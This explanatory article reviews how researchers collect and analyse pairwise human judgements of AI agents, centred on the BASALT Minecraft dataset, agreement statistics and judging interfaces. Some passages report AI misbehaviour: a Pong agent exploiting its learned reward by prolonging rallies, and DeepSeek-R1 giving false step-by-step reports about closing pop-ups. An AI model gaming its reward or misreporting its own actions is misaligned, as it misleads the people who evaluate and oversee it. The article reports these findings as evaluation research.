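# Pairwise human judgements of AI agent behaviour: collection, written justifications and reliability

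## What is a pairwise judgement of agent behaviour, and why use one?

A pairwise judgement of agent behaviour is a person's decision about which of two AI agents did a task better. Researchers collect hundreds or thousands of these judgements, mostly for tasks where no program can score performance well, and use them to rank agents or train new ones.

One such task comes from Minecraft, a video game in which players dig, build and explore in a world made of blocks. *BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that starts in steep hills with some tools, two buckets of water and a snowball. It has to build a beautiful waterfall and take a picture of it from a good angle. Minecraft has no camera, so throwing the snowball counts as taking the picture. Two agents attempt this from the same starting point. A person then watches the two videos side by side, marks the left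 or right player as better overall or declares a draw, and types a reason of at least 100 characters. One judge wrote that the left player could not even get up the side of a mountain, while the right one never finished the job but at least seemed to know how to move around. The answer distinguishes the two agents even though neither seems to have completed the task.

### Agents, trajectories and judges

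An agent is a system that takes a series of actions in an environment, such as a game, a computer desktop or a robot's surroundings. At each time step t, the agent receives an observation o_t and sends back an action a_t, in the notation of *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). A trajectory is the full record of one attempt, with observations and actions in order: o_0, a_0, o_1, a_1 and so on. In the Minecraft tasks, an observation is an image of 640 by 360 pixels, an action is a combination of key presses and mouse movements, and the game runs at 20 steps a second, so three minutes of play produce 3,600 observations and 3,600 actions. A segment is a short stretch of a trajectory. Christiano and colleagues used segments of one to two seconds.

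People watch a video of a trajectory rather than reading it in this form, and the video omits some information. Christiano and colleagues worked partly with simulated robots whose standard scoring rule penalises large torques, the twisting forces at the joints. They removed the penalty because a person watching the robot cannot see torque.

A judge is a person who compares the two videos, and an automated judge is a model that does the same work. The criterion is the quality they compare, such as task success, safety or how human-like the agent seems. Which video the judge prefers can depend on the criterion. The Minecraft judges answered questions about several criteria for every pair, a format that Milani and colleagues call a dense comparison.

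### Tasks that no program can score

Agents commonly learn by reinforcement learning, in which a program called a reward function returns a number for what the agent does and the agent adjusts its behaviour to raise that number. This works well for some tasks. Alongside the waterfall task, Milani and colleagues include one in which the agent must make a diamond shovel and earns reward each time it obtains the next item it needs. Nobody has a comparable reward function for a beautiful waterfall. Its designer would have to list the acceptable and forbidden outcomes in advance, and beauty is partly a matter of taste. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. The reward would have to be calculated from the robot's sensor readings, and it is unclear how.

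The alternatives to pairwise judgement have known defects. Milani and colleagues counted right mouse clicks as a proxy for blocks placed, and movement keys as a proxy for distance travelled. They advise against training an agent on such counts because it can easily exploit them, for example by clicking often without building anything. Another option is to train the agent to imitate a person demonstrating the task. This fails when nobody can perform the behaviour, as with a robot that has many joints and a body quite unlike a human one, though a judge can still recognise when such a robot does a good backflip. In *Lecture 8* of his course on training models from human feedback, Lambert makes the general point that people can reliably say which of two answers is better long before they could write the better one.

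Even when a program can check success, the check may be too coarse to tell agents apart. In *Offline Preference-Based Trajectory Evaluation*, Diaz (2026) found that success-or-failure scores left agents tied on roughly 75% of instances across a range of benchmarks. Comparing trajectories by how they progressed over time reduced ties to roughly 35%. The comparison used a formula, not human judges, so the result shows only how much information success-or-failure scores lose.

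### Ranking agents and training them

Some researchers use pairwise judgements to rank agents. For *RoboArena* (2025), evaluators at seven academic institutions ran more than 600 paired trials of seven robot policies, the programs that control a robot's movements. Each evaluator could choose the tasks and surroundings freely but had to compare the two policies without knowing which was which. In *CoArena* (2026), people compare agents that operate computers, on whatever tasks its users submit. In *3D GameDev Arena* (2026), participants play two browser games that different coding agents built for the same task and vote for the better one, so they judge the outcome and not the trajectory. All three projects use a statistical model to turn the votes into one rating per agent.

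Other researchers use the comparisons to train an agent rather than to rank several. They fit a reward model, which predicts how good a piece of behaviour is, and the agent learns from its scores. The model can score behaviour that no person has looked at, which saves a great deal of human time. But an error does more harm in a reward model than in a ranking, because the agent learns to pursue whatever the model wrongly scores highly. Christiano and colleagues saw this when they gathered comparisons only at the start of training, with a program standing in for the judge. In the table-tennis game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, so rallies went on indefinitely. Gathering comparisons throughout training lets the judge correct such behaviour as it appears.

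The same data can serve both purposes. Milani and colleagues collected their comparisons to rank the entries in a competition, and later proposed using them to train reward models.

The statistics behind all this are older than computers. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone wanted to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of handwriting or of children's drawings. Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, started from the observation that a person who compares the same two specimens on different occasions does not always give the same answer. He supposed that each specimen produces an impression of quality, and that the impression varies around a typical value. Two specimens of similar quality will then swap places often, and two very different ones hardly ever. In its simplest form, which assumes that impressions of every specimen vary equally and independently,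 his law reads

S₁ − S₂ = √2 · x₁₂

where S₁ and S₂ are the positions of the two specimens on the scale, and x₁₂ is the number of standard deviations that corresponds, on a normal curve, to the share of judgements in which specimen 1 won. The unit is the spread of impressions of a single specimen. If specimen 1 wins half the time, x₁₂ is 0 and the two sit at the same point. If it wins 76% of the time, x₁₂ is about 0.71 and they lie one unit apart. So the judge's wavering, which looks like a nuisance, is what supplies the distances: a judge who never wavered would reveal only the order. Thurstone extended the law from one observer to a group in which each person judges each pair once. He thought this safe as long as prejudices for or against particular elements did not split the group.

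Ninety years later Christiano and colleagues built a training method on comparisons of short clips. Three processes ran at the same time:

1. The agent acted in its environment and learned to maximise the reward that the reward model predicted.
2. Software picked pairs of clips from the agent's recent behaviour, favouring pairs on which several versions of the reward model disagreed, and sent them to a judge. The judge chose one clip, called them equal or declined to compare them.
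3. The reward model updated to fit all the answers so far. It added up its predicted reward over each clip and converted the difference between the two totals into a probability that the judge would prefer one, using the Bradley-Terry model. The researchers also allowed for a 10% chance that any given answer was random.

Judges took three to five seconds per answer. With 700 answers, the agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on a set of simulated robot tasks, although they never saw the true reward. Atari video games took 5,500 answers, and the results were worse. In one of them, Qbert, the agent never learned to clear the first level from human answers, perhaps because a second or two of that game is hard to understand. A simulated one-legged robot also learned to do backflips and land upright, a behaviour for which no reward function existed, from 900 comparisons that the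 researchers made themselves in under an hour. The approach has since spread well beyond games and robotics, and Lambert reports that almost everyone who trains language models on human preferences now uses pairwise rankings.

### Comparing against scoring

Christiano and colleagues found it much easier for people to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores, especially on the robot tasks. They report this from experience and give no measurement of it. They did measure whether a reward model learns better from comparisons or from exact scores, using a program to supply the answers. Comparisons did much better on the robot tasks, where the size of the rewards varied widely. On the Atari games, neither was consistently better.

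Milani and colleagues add a practical difficulty with scoring an agent on its own. If the agent gets halfway through a task and the judge has nothing to compare it with, it is hard to decide what score it deserves, and harder to ensure that the same score means the same thing for next year's agent. A comparison avoids this problem because the judge doesn't need a personal scoring scale.

However, a comparison shows only which of two options is better, not whether either is good. In Thurstone's terms, the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. In *3D GameDev Arena*, a participant may vote that both games are bad, but the ranking counts this as half a win for each side, just as it counts a tie between two excellent games. *AgentLens* (2026) describes an automated judge for coding agents with the same limitation. It scores the gap between two agents, so two that fail in identical ways are rated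 equal.

The usual remedy is to include something of known quality in the comparison. For *Remote Labor Index* (2025), evaluators compared agents' work on freelance-style projects with other agents' work to get a relative score, and with human work to get a separate automation rate. Milani and colleagues included two human experts among the players, and both finished far above the best program, which would otherwise have looked like a success.

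The best direct test of pairwise comparison against scoring used paintings, not agents. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) recruited 15 specialists in Chinese painting and gave each group of five a set of 50 paintings. The experts first rated every painting from 1 to 5 on five qualities, such as composition and brush technique, using reference paintings to show what each score meant. After two days' rest, they compared the paintings in pairs on the same qualities, covering 612 of the 1,225 possible pairs in each set. The researchers then turned each expert's answers into a ranking and correlated it with the whole group's ranking.

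| | Pairs | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements collected | 45,900 | 3,750 |
| Correlation of each judge with the group ranking (1 = same order) | 0.777 to 0.923 | 0.714 to 0.870 |
| Kendall's W, agreement among all judges' rankings (1 = same order) | 0.795 | 0.697 |
| Expert time | about 108 hours | about 7 hours |

Pairwise comparisons did better than ratings, apparently because the experts used the rating scale differently. One expert's average mark was 2.30 and another's was 3.65. One gave the extreme marks of 1 or 5 to a tenth of the paintings, another to four fifths. Such differences distort an average of ratings but do not affect a comparison.

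The advantage is moderate, though, and comparing took about fifteen times as many hours as rating. The study used the same judges and paintings for both methods but didn't match the time, so we don't know how well the experts would have rated the paintings if they had spent 108 hours on it. The experts also knew the paintings before they compared them, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out an effect of this familiarity. And a judge can see a whole painting at once, but has to remember a trajectory that unfolds over seconds or minutes. For agents, the belief that people compare more reliably than they score rests on researchers' experience and on results like this one from other fields. It is probably right, but the size of the benefit is unknown.

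### Measuring agreement

Whether judges are reliable depends partly on whether they agree. The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of items on which two judges give the same answer. Suppose judges A and B each watch the same 100 pairs of videos and say whether the left or the right agent did better. The counts below come from a worked example in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008), with the two categories renamed.

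| | B says left | B says right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A says left | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| A says right | 20 | 50 | 70 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The judges agree on 20 + 50 = 70 pairs, or 70%. But two people who tossed coins would agree on about half. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the observed agreement, here 0.70. P_e is the agreement expected if each judge chose left and right at the same rates but ignored the videos. A says left 30% of the time and B 40%, so by chance they would both say left on 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 of the pairs and both say right on 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. Adding these gives P_e = 0.54, so kappa is (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) = 0.16 / 0.46, or about 0.35. The judges achieved roughly a third of the agreement possible beyond chance. Kappa is 1 when they always agree, 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative when they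 agree less often.

The correction matters most when one answer dominates. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* (Bland, 2015) gives two examples in which observers agree on 80 items out of 100. In one, kappa is 0.37. In the other, one observer answers "no" to everything while the other answers "no" 80 times, and kappa is 0.00. This is a minor problem for left-or-right choices as long as the software places the two agents at random, because the answers then split about evenly. It is a bigger problem for questions such as whether the player made a waterfall at all, if nearly every answer is "no". Chance agreement also depends on the number of options. Two judges answering at random agree half the time with two options and a third of the time with three, so a percentage from a form that allows draws cannot be compared directly with one from a form that does not.

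Kappa in this form handles two judges who have both seen every item. Agent evaluations often have dozens of judges who each see a few pairs, and for these Krippendorff's alpha is more convenient. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff’s Alpha-Reliability*, defines it through disagreement:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance, calculated from all the judges' answers pooled. In the table above, D_o is 0.30. Two answers drawn at random from the pool of 70 lefts and 130 rights differ with probability 0.457, so alpha is 1 − 0.30 / 0.457, or about 0.34. That is close to kappa, as it usually is in simple cases. Alpha can also be used with any number of judges and when answers are missing, though a pair that only one judge has seen adds nothing. An analyst can also give some disagreements more weight than others, for example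 by counting left against right as a larger disagreement than left against draw.

Bland reproduces two verbal scales for kappa, both of which call values between 0.21 and 0.40 "fair" and start "good" or "substantial" at 0.61. He regards them only as a guide, since how much agreement is enough depends on the use. When the painting experts compared single pairs, their alpha was 0.373, against 0.309 when Zhao and colleagues converted the same experts' ratings into choices between the same pairs. Both figures are only fair, yet the rankings built from those comparisons agreed closely, because each was based on hundreds of answers and much of the inconsistency averaged out. Low agreement on single pairs therefore harms a ranking less than one might expect, provided there are enough pairs and the judges' errors are not all in the same direction.

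Agreement between judges cannot reveal errors they share. Artstein and Poesio warn that two observers may share a prejudice and both be wrong. If every judge of the waterfall videos preferred whichever player moved faster, kappa and alpha would be close to 1, and the resulting league table would rank players by speed.

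## What does a dense comparison ask of a judge?

If the judges of the waterfall videos were choosing the faster player, nobody could tell from their choices alone. A dense comparison makes this easier to detect because each judge also answers separate questions about the same pair, such as which player moved more efficiently and which took the better picture. The fullest example is the BASALT Evaluation and Demonstrations Dataset (BEDD), which Milani and colleagues built from a 2022 Minecraft competition.

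The BASALT (Benchmark for Agents that Solve Almost-Lifelike Tasks) competition first ran in 2021 with a much simpler procedure. *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes how a contractor watched two videos and decided which agent had completed the task better. To award a side prize for human-like behaviour, the organisers had people compare the agents again on that criterion alone.

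For 2022 the organisers hired crowd workers and put all the questions about a pair on one page. Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback*, report that judges called 80% of comparisons a draw in 2021, but only 28% to 44% in 2022, depending on the task. Several things changed between the two years and nobody varied them one at a time, so the cause of the drop is unclear. The longer form may have helped, since its instructions told judges that the specific questions might help them decide. But the agents had also improved, and the organisers think the change of workforce may have played a part.

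### Four tasks and seventeen players

Entrants had to supply an agent for each of four tasks. In the cave task, the agent starts on a plain and has three minutes to find a natural cave, without digging down from the surface, and end the attempt once inside. The waterfall and animal pen tasks each allow five minutes. In the pen task, the agent starts in a village and must build a fenced, gated pen next to one of the houses, then lure in at least two animals of the same kind. In the house task, it has twelve minutes to build a new house in the style of the village and then turn slowly so the viewer can see the walls and roof. In both village tasks, the agent must not harm the village, for example by attacking villagers or taking animals out of existing pens.

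Under the 2022 rules, entrants had to take the picture of the waterfall by pressing the Escape key, which also ended the attempt, but the judges' form still described throwing a snowball. A judge who took the form literally might have expected to see a throw.

Sixty-three teams took part, and BEDD covers the top 13. It adds four players for reference:

- two human experts, both of them authors of the BEDD paper
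- an agent that acts at random
- a cloning baseline, meaning an agent trained to imitate recordings of people doing the task. The organisers made it from VPT, a model that OpenAI had trained on videos of Minecraft play.

The two best teams used very different methods. GoUp, the winner, noticed that every task involves walking around, finding a target and then doing something there. The team trained image-recognition models to spot the targets, such as caves, animals and flat ground, and wrote fixed scripts for much of the rest. It built its house using prepared sequences of actions for pillars, walls and doors. UniTeam, in second place, searched the human recordings for the moment most like the agent's current situation and copied what the person did next. It searched again when the two situations became too different, or after 128 steps.

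### One form from top to bottom

The judges were 65 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, who had passed a short test of Minecraft knowledge. When a worker accepted a job, software picked one of the four tasks at random, then picked the two players whose comparison would most reduce uncertainty in the rankings.

On the waterfall form, the judge first read how the competition would use the answers and what the players had been trying to do. Links led to examples of good attempts, with reasons why they were good. Below these were the two videos, side by side, and then two direct questions about what each player had achieved:

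- whether the player had made a waterfall
- whether the player was facing a waterfall made by a player, not a natural one, when the video stopped

The judge could tick the left player, the right player or both. Four questions followed about which player moved more efficiently, chose the better location, took the better picture and seemed more human-like "rather than a bot or computer player". The judge could answer each with left, right, draw or "not applicable". At the bottom of the page, the judge said which player was better overall and typed a reason. Only these last two items were compulsory.

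The other forms followed the same plan with different questions. On the cave form, judges said which player was better at noticing caves that came into view, and which was better at realising it had found one. The house form had questions on location, building materials, tidiness and how well the house matched the village. The pen form relied much more on direct questions. It had six, including whether the animals could escape and whether the pen had a gate.

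Counting the overall choice but not the written reason, the forms account exactly for the 27,905 answers that Milani and colleagues report:

| Task | Comparisons | Direct questions | Comparative questions | Overall choice | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cave | 722 | 1 | 7 | 1 | 6,498 |
| Waterfall | 682 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4,774 |
| Animal pen | 914 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 10,054 |
| House | 731 | 1 | 7 | 1 | 6,579 |
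| Total | 3,049 | | | | 27,905 |

That is about nine answers per comparison. The total matches the number of questions on the forms so exactly that it probably includes questions judges skipped or marked "not applicable". The number of informative answers is therefore probably lower.

Judges using the waterfall form had to answer "draw" on location if neither player had made a waterfall, and "draw" on the picture if neither had photographed one. A draw on the picture can therefore mean that the two pictures were equally good or that neither player photographed a waterfall. An analyst can tell these cases apart only from the answers to the direct questions, which is a small reason to include both direct and comparative questions on one form.

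### What the extra answers reveal

According to the judges, GoUp created waterfalls at a rate closer to the human experts' than the other programs did, but it did poorly on everything else, including the location and the picture. A record of whether the agent made a waterfall would not have shown these weaknesses.

Ryu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models*, later re-examined the same recordings and found a likely reason. GoUp's script could place the water, but the agent sometimes froze once it was underwater. When they counted an attempt as successful only if it also ended with the waterfall in view, GoUp succeeded in 36% of its attempts and the humans in all of theirs.

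In the cave task, GoUp searched reasonably well and reached areas where caves were likely, but still struggled to find caves. Milani and colleagues suspect that the problem lies in the part of the system that recognises a cave in an image. This is useful to a developer because an overall loss to a human expert would not have indicated whether to work on the agent's movement, searching or image recognition.

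The house task shows that judges can see large differences between agents with similar success rates. Ryu and colleagues counted 91% of GoUp's houses and 100% of the humans' as successes. The 2022 judges placed them much further apart, with the two humans scoring about 2.3 on this task and GoUp 1.1 on the competition's scale, where 0 is the average player. GoUp was still far ahead of every other program, none of which scored above 0.04.

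These profiles use only part of the data counted in the headline figure. Milani and colleagues described GoUp, UniTeam, the baseline, the random agent and the two humans using only the 394 comparisons among those six players. Each player appeared in roughly 33 comparisons per task, which is enough to reveal a large weakness but not to rank similar agents on each of seven qualities.

Milani and colleagues also suggest a check on whether the judges answered sensibly. The random agent should score badly on every question except the one about harming the village, because an agent that achieves nothing will seldom do much damage. The check can catch carelessness, since the random agent would have scored about average on everything if workers had clicked through the form without watching. It is weaker against a judge who watched, disliked the random agent and marked it down throughout, because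 only the harm question would expose that judge.

### Nine answers from one judge

Nine answers about one pair are not nine independent observations. The same person gives all of them after watching the same two videos, so an unusual judge or an unlucky attempt affects the whole form. Suppose an analyst averages n answers that are all meant to measure one underlying quality, and any two of them have a correlation of r. The average is then worth only as much as this number of independent answers:

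n / (1 + (n − 1) r)

Nine answers with a correlation of 0.5 carry as much information on overall quality as 9 / 5, or 1.8, independent answers. If that held for every form in BEDD, the 27,905 answers would be equivalent to about 5,500 independent ones. The 0.5 is only an illustration, because Milani and colleagues published the answers but not the correlations between them. Even the 3,049 forms are not fully independent, since around ten workers filled in more than 100 each.

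For *GAMEGO* (2026), six experts played pairs of games that coding agents had built and compared them on fidelity to the original idea, playability and overall quality. The paper explains that its win and loss totals count reviewers' judgements, not separate tasks. If all six experts prefer the same game, we have more evidence about that game, but not evidence that the agent that built it would win on another task.

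Some of the dependence in BEDD follows from the questions themselves. If a player builds no pen, the pen can't have a gate, be next to a house, contain two animals of the same type or contain only one type of animal. Answering "no" to the question about building a pen therefore settles four more of the six direct answers. This must have happened often, because Ryu and colleagues found no successful pens among the attempts by UniTeam, the cloning baseline and another entrant, KAIROS.

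A subtler problem is the halo effect, in which a person's general impression of something influences their answers to specific questions about it. *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Multi-Criteria Crowd Assessment* (2024) describes it as a failure to discriminate between criteria. A judge who has decided that the left player is a clumsy bot might mark down its choice of location without really considering the location. Putting the overall choice last, as BEDD's form did, may help a little, but a judge can already form an opinion while watching the videos.

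No study seems to have measured the halo effect for agent trajectories, so the evidence has to come from other kinds of judging. The 2024 study found that when crowd workers scored several criteria at once on a five-point scale, their scores bunched together, which it interpreted as a likely sign of a halo. A closer case is *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026), in which people rated other people's conversations with a recommendation program. For conversations about films, their ratings of the outcome, the interaction and the program's competence merged into what the study calls "a single global quality signal". Ratings of social aspects remained more distinct, though these aspects were harder to assess.

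However, correlated ratings do not prove a halo effect. A program that understands its user well may really be better in several ways, and a Minecraft agent that can navigate has a better chance of both finding a cave and looking human while it does so. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) shows how hard it is to separate the two explanations. In essay marking, human raters' raw scores for different traits had correlations of 0.54 to 0.74. After the study allowed for essay quality and rater severity, the estimated correlations were 0.00 to 0.26 when the human raters were analysed alone, but 0.36 to 0.59 when the same raters were analysed together with automated judges. The human scores were identical in both analyses, so a single estimate of the halo effect in BEDD would not settle much either.

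BEDD's results suggest that the judges did not simply repeat one verdict nine times. In the cave task, they gave GoUp some credit for searching and navigating even though it found few caves. The waterfall task is weaker evidence. The judges gave GoUp credit for the factual question of whether it had made a waterfall, but low marks on all the matters of opinion. We would expect this if GoUp really was bad at choosing a location and taking a picture, but also if the judges marked it down just for looking like a bot.

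This matters for one of the uses Milani and colleagues propose for the data, learning which factors most influence people's overall assessments. Suppose the player that seems more human-like nearly always wins overall. Judges may value human-likeness, or they may describe whichever player they prefer as more human-like. Their answers on the form are not enough to tell which explanation is right, because the same person gives both answers in one sitting.

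A better test would have different people judge different criteria. The 2021 competition partly did this by collecting judgements of human-likeness in separate comparisons. KAIROS won both the human-likeness prize and the competition as a whole, so success and human-likeness can go together even when judges do not answer both questions on one form. But this is one winner among ten teams, and Shah and colleagues do not say whether different people made the two sets of comparisons. Separate judging would also take more of the judges' time. Workers spent about five minutes on each BEDD form, including the videos, and asking its nine questions separately would require nine people to watch the same pair. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the dense form and have separate judges answer single questions for a small sample of pairs. If their answers differed noticeably from those on the dense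 form, the analyst would know that the questions were influencing each other.

### Minecraft agents since 2022

BEDD's rankings describe the agents of 2022, and Minecraft agents have become much more capable since then. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, October 2026) reports that four agents defeated the Ender Dragon, the game's final opponent, after 27 hours and 14 minutes, 2,783 programs and 605 deaths. These agents controlled their players by writing code for a software library, whereas BASALT agents have to work from the screen with a keyboard and mouse. It is also clear when the dragon is dead, so nobody needed a human judge to decide whether the agents had succeeded.

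Progress on the BASALT tasks themselves has been more uneven. *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents* (2024) traced the cloning baseline's trouble with waterfalls, pens and houses to its short memory, which kept it from carrying out long plans. The agent that Ryu and colleagues built, called Mirror, has a longer one. One model generates a short video of what a skilled player would do next, and a second model works out the key presses and mouse movements that would make it happen. The second model learns by trying things in the game and seeing what follows. Ryu and colleagues tested one version that learned only in this way and another that learned from recordings of people's key presses and mouse movements. They compared both with the BEDD recordings:

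| Success rate | Cloning baseline | UniTeam | GoUp | Mirror, own practice only | Mirror, with human actions | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cave | 27% | 64% | 36% | 82% | 91% | 95% |
| Waterfall | 0% | 0% | 36% | 36% | 45% | 100% |
| Animal pen | 0% | 0% | 18% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| House | 0% | 0% | 91% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Mirror finds caves nearly as well as people do. It can also make waterfalls without a script, which no other learned agent in the comparison managed. But it has never built a pen or a house that counted as a success, and GoUp's scripts from 2022 still lead on both tasks. The percentages are rough because each task had only eleven test worlds, so the difference between 36% and 45% on the waterfall task is a single world.

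Ryu and colleagues reused BEDD's recordings and the competition's test worlds, but not the human judgements, and collected no new ones. They chose objective criteria for fairness, although the protocol that Milani and colleagues recommend requires human judges for the final evaluation. Under these criteria, an ugly waterfall counts as much as a beautiful one, as long as it is in view at the end. GoUp and the version of Mirror that learned only from its own practice are tied at 36%, and we don't know which of them people would prefer for its waterfall or its picture.

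## What should judges see and answer, and who should judge?

Finding out whether people prefer GoUp's waterfalls or Mirror's would require collecting new comparisons. Whoever collected them would have to decide how much of each attempt to show, which attempts to pair, what answers to accept and whom to ask. Each choice can change the result, and researchers have tested only a few of them directly.

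### What the judge sees

The shortest format is a clip, like those that Christiano and colleagues' judges compared in a few seconds. A clip shows how an agent moves, but rarely whether it completes its task. For example, a two-second clip of a Minecraft player carrying a bucket of water doesn't show whether the player goes on to make a waterfall.

A whole video shows the outcome, but judges may not watch all of it. In BEDD's house task, an attempt could last up to twelve minutes. Milani and colleagues report that workers spent an average of just over six minutes on each house comparison, including the time to answer the questions. Unless most attempts ended early, many judges must have skipped ahead or sped up the videos.

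Even attentive judges miss details. Lyu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *FARPLS*, asked twelve people to compare 36 pairs of videos in which a simulated robot arm moved a can from one table to another. They then interviewed each person while replaying a recording of the session. One person had not noticed the can bump the table. Several wanted to know how hard the robot pressed on things or how much power it used, which a video cannot show. Another at first thought the robot must never knock a can over, but decided collisions mattered less after seeing it pick up a fallen can, so his early and late answers presumably followed different standards.

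A text log is quick to read and can include details that the video lacks. In *BrowserArena* (Anupam, Brown and colleagues, 2025), people set a task for two web-browsing agents, then saw each agent's final answer, an animated image of its browser and a log of its steps. The log contains the agent's own statement of what it was trying to do at each step, which can mislead. DeepSeek-R1, a language model that cannot process images, consistently misled users about closing pop-up banners, which it could not detect. It also came first among the five models, though we don't know whether its false reports helped. A written plan is even weaker evidence, because it describes only what the agent intends to do.

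Anupam and colleagues compared these formats, but only on 25 tasks and with an automated judge, GPT-4o. It agreed with the users' votes 79% of the time when given only the logs, 68% when given the logs and images, and 48% when given only the images. Human judges may well differ from GPT-4o, since people are used to watching a screen.

Another option is to show the judge only the finished product. In *LH-Bench* (2026), people compare two web interfaces that agents built from the same design, with a link to the original for reference. If the product is interactive, the judge should be able to try it. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (Chi, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a game that compiles correctly but freezes when the scene changes. A judge would soon notice this by playing the game, but not by looking at a screenshot.

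But an agent can work badly and still produce a good result. In *OSWorld-Pro*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that operate a computer and found that Claude Opus 5 sometimes took more than 50 steps unrelated to its current goal, yet still completed the task. A judge who saw only the resulting files would not know about the wasted steps, or about harmful ones such as deleting something unrelated. Judges therefore need to see at least part of the trajectory to answer questions about efficiency or safety.

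Showing judges the whole trajectory soon becomes impractical. Wang and colleagues had people label every step of trajectories that could run to hundreds of steps, and each task took an annotator between 5 and 20 hours. Labelling is much slower than watching, and these were not pairwise comparisons, but even watching two runs as long as the 27-hour game in which agents defeated the Ender Dragon would take more than two days. *CoArena* gives judges both the final results and replays of both trajectories. This seems best for long tasks, because a judge can start with the results and check the replay when something looks suspicious.

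### An interface that points to the important moments

Lyu and colleagues built the FARPLS interface to deal with the problems their interviewees described. It shows two videos side by side, with buttons that jump to a particular moment, such as a collision, the pick-up or the can's highest point, and loop that part of the video. A chart shows the feature on which each trajectory is furthest from the average, for example an unusually long path.

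FARPLS also controls the order of the pairs. It begins with pairs of trajectories that differ a lot, so judges learn what range of behaviour to expect, then moves on to similar ones. About every ten pairs, it repeats one that the judge has already answered. The judge then sees a message praising their care if the two answers match, or suggesting a rest if they don't.

In the main test, 21 people used FARPLS and 21 used a plain interface with two videos and a progress bar. Everyone compared 105 different pairs and answered ten of them twice. FARPLS users gave the same answer on 89% of the repeated pairs, against 79% for the others. They also took 39% longer, or about 16 seconds per pair instead of 12.

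The test changed the buttons, the charts, the order and the feedback together, so we can't tell which of them helped. Consistent answers may also be wrong. If a chart highlights path length every time a pair appears, a judge who simply follows the chart will look consistent. The two groups gave almost identical ratings when asked whether they might have overlooked important details, so asking judges this is a poor way to test an interface.

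### Which attempts to pair

The simplest method is to draw two agents at random, as Anupam and colleagues did with language models and *RoboArena* does with robot policies. This is fair to every agent, but it uses judges' time on pairs where the better agent is already obvious.

Both agents should attempt the same task from the same start, however the researcher picks them. BEDD's software only paired videos that shared a seed, the number Minecraft uses to generate a world, so both players faced the same surroundings. In *CoArena*, the two agents receive identical instructions, files and time limits, and start at the same time on fresh virtual machines.

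Comparing robots takes more manual work. A *RoboArena* evaluator chooses a task, arranges the objects, runs one policy, then restores the scene as closely as possible and runs the other. The next pair can involve a different task in a different room. This variety means the ranking covers a wide range of tasks and settings, but it makes it hard to study one factor at a time, such as the camera angle. *RoboColosseum* (2026), which describes a newer robot arena, lists this difficulty as a limitation of *RoboArena*, along with its use of only one type of robot.

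A third method favours pairs whose result is uncertain. Milani and colleagues did this with TrueSkill, and *RoboColosseum* suggests it for robots because each trial is costly. *CoArena* gives a rule that also favours agents with few comparisons so far. The chance of drawing an agent is proportional to

1 / √(n + κ)

where n is the number of rated comparisons the agent has had and κ is a positive constant. If κ is 1, a newcomer has a weight of 1 and an agent with 99 comparisons has a weight of 0.1, so the newcomer is ten times as likely to come up. The software then prefers an opponent with a similar rating, though every agent keeps some chance of selection.

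These close pairs are useful for the ranking but hard to judge. FARPLS instead begins with pairs that differ obviously. A reasonable compromise would be to give each new judge a few easy pairs as practice, then switch to close ones.

Users can also influence the pairing. In *DSArena* (2026), where agents analyse data that users supply, the user selects one model and the platform adds a second. This probably gives popular models more comparisons, and on the kinds of task that their fans favour. The *CoArena* design avoids this by picking agents without using anything the user supplies.

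### Comparing groups instead of pairs

A judge can also compare one group of trajectories with another. Hwang, Weihs and colleagues (2023), in *Promptable Behaviors*, tested this with a simulated robot that searches houses for objects. Five weights set the priority given to saving time, taking a short path, exploring the house, seeing many objects and staying safe. Someone with a sleeping child would want a high weight on safety, and someone in a hurry would want one on time.

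The researchers tried to infer the right weights from judges' choices. Judges chose between two trajectories in the ordinary version and between two sets of trajectories in the group version. The robot used the same weights for every trajectory in a set, so if those weights made it cautious, the judge could see this several times instead of once.

To test the inferred weights, the researchers showed people a scenario and two new trajectories, one generated for that scenario and one for a different scenario. The win rate is how often people preferred the trajectory generated for the scenario they were shown. The researchers also compared the inferred weights with weights chosen by experts, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when the proportions are the same.

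| | Choices made | Trajectories shown | Win rate | Similarity to experts' weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 50 | 100 | 55.2% | 0.36 |
| Groups of two | 25 | 100 | 65.0% | 0.94 |
| Groups of five | 10 | 100 | 58.8% | 0.86 |

Hwang and colleagues describe group comparison as 17.8% more effective than pairwise comparison. This is a relative increase. The win rate was 55.2% with pairwise comparison and 65.0% with group comparison, a gain of 9.8 percentage points. Guessing would give 50%, so fifty pairs had revealed very little about people's preferences. ChatGPT did better than pairwise comparison, at 60.0%, when it set the weights from a written instruction. Both comparison methods showed people 100 trajectories, so the advantage of group comparison did not come from seeing more behaviour.

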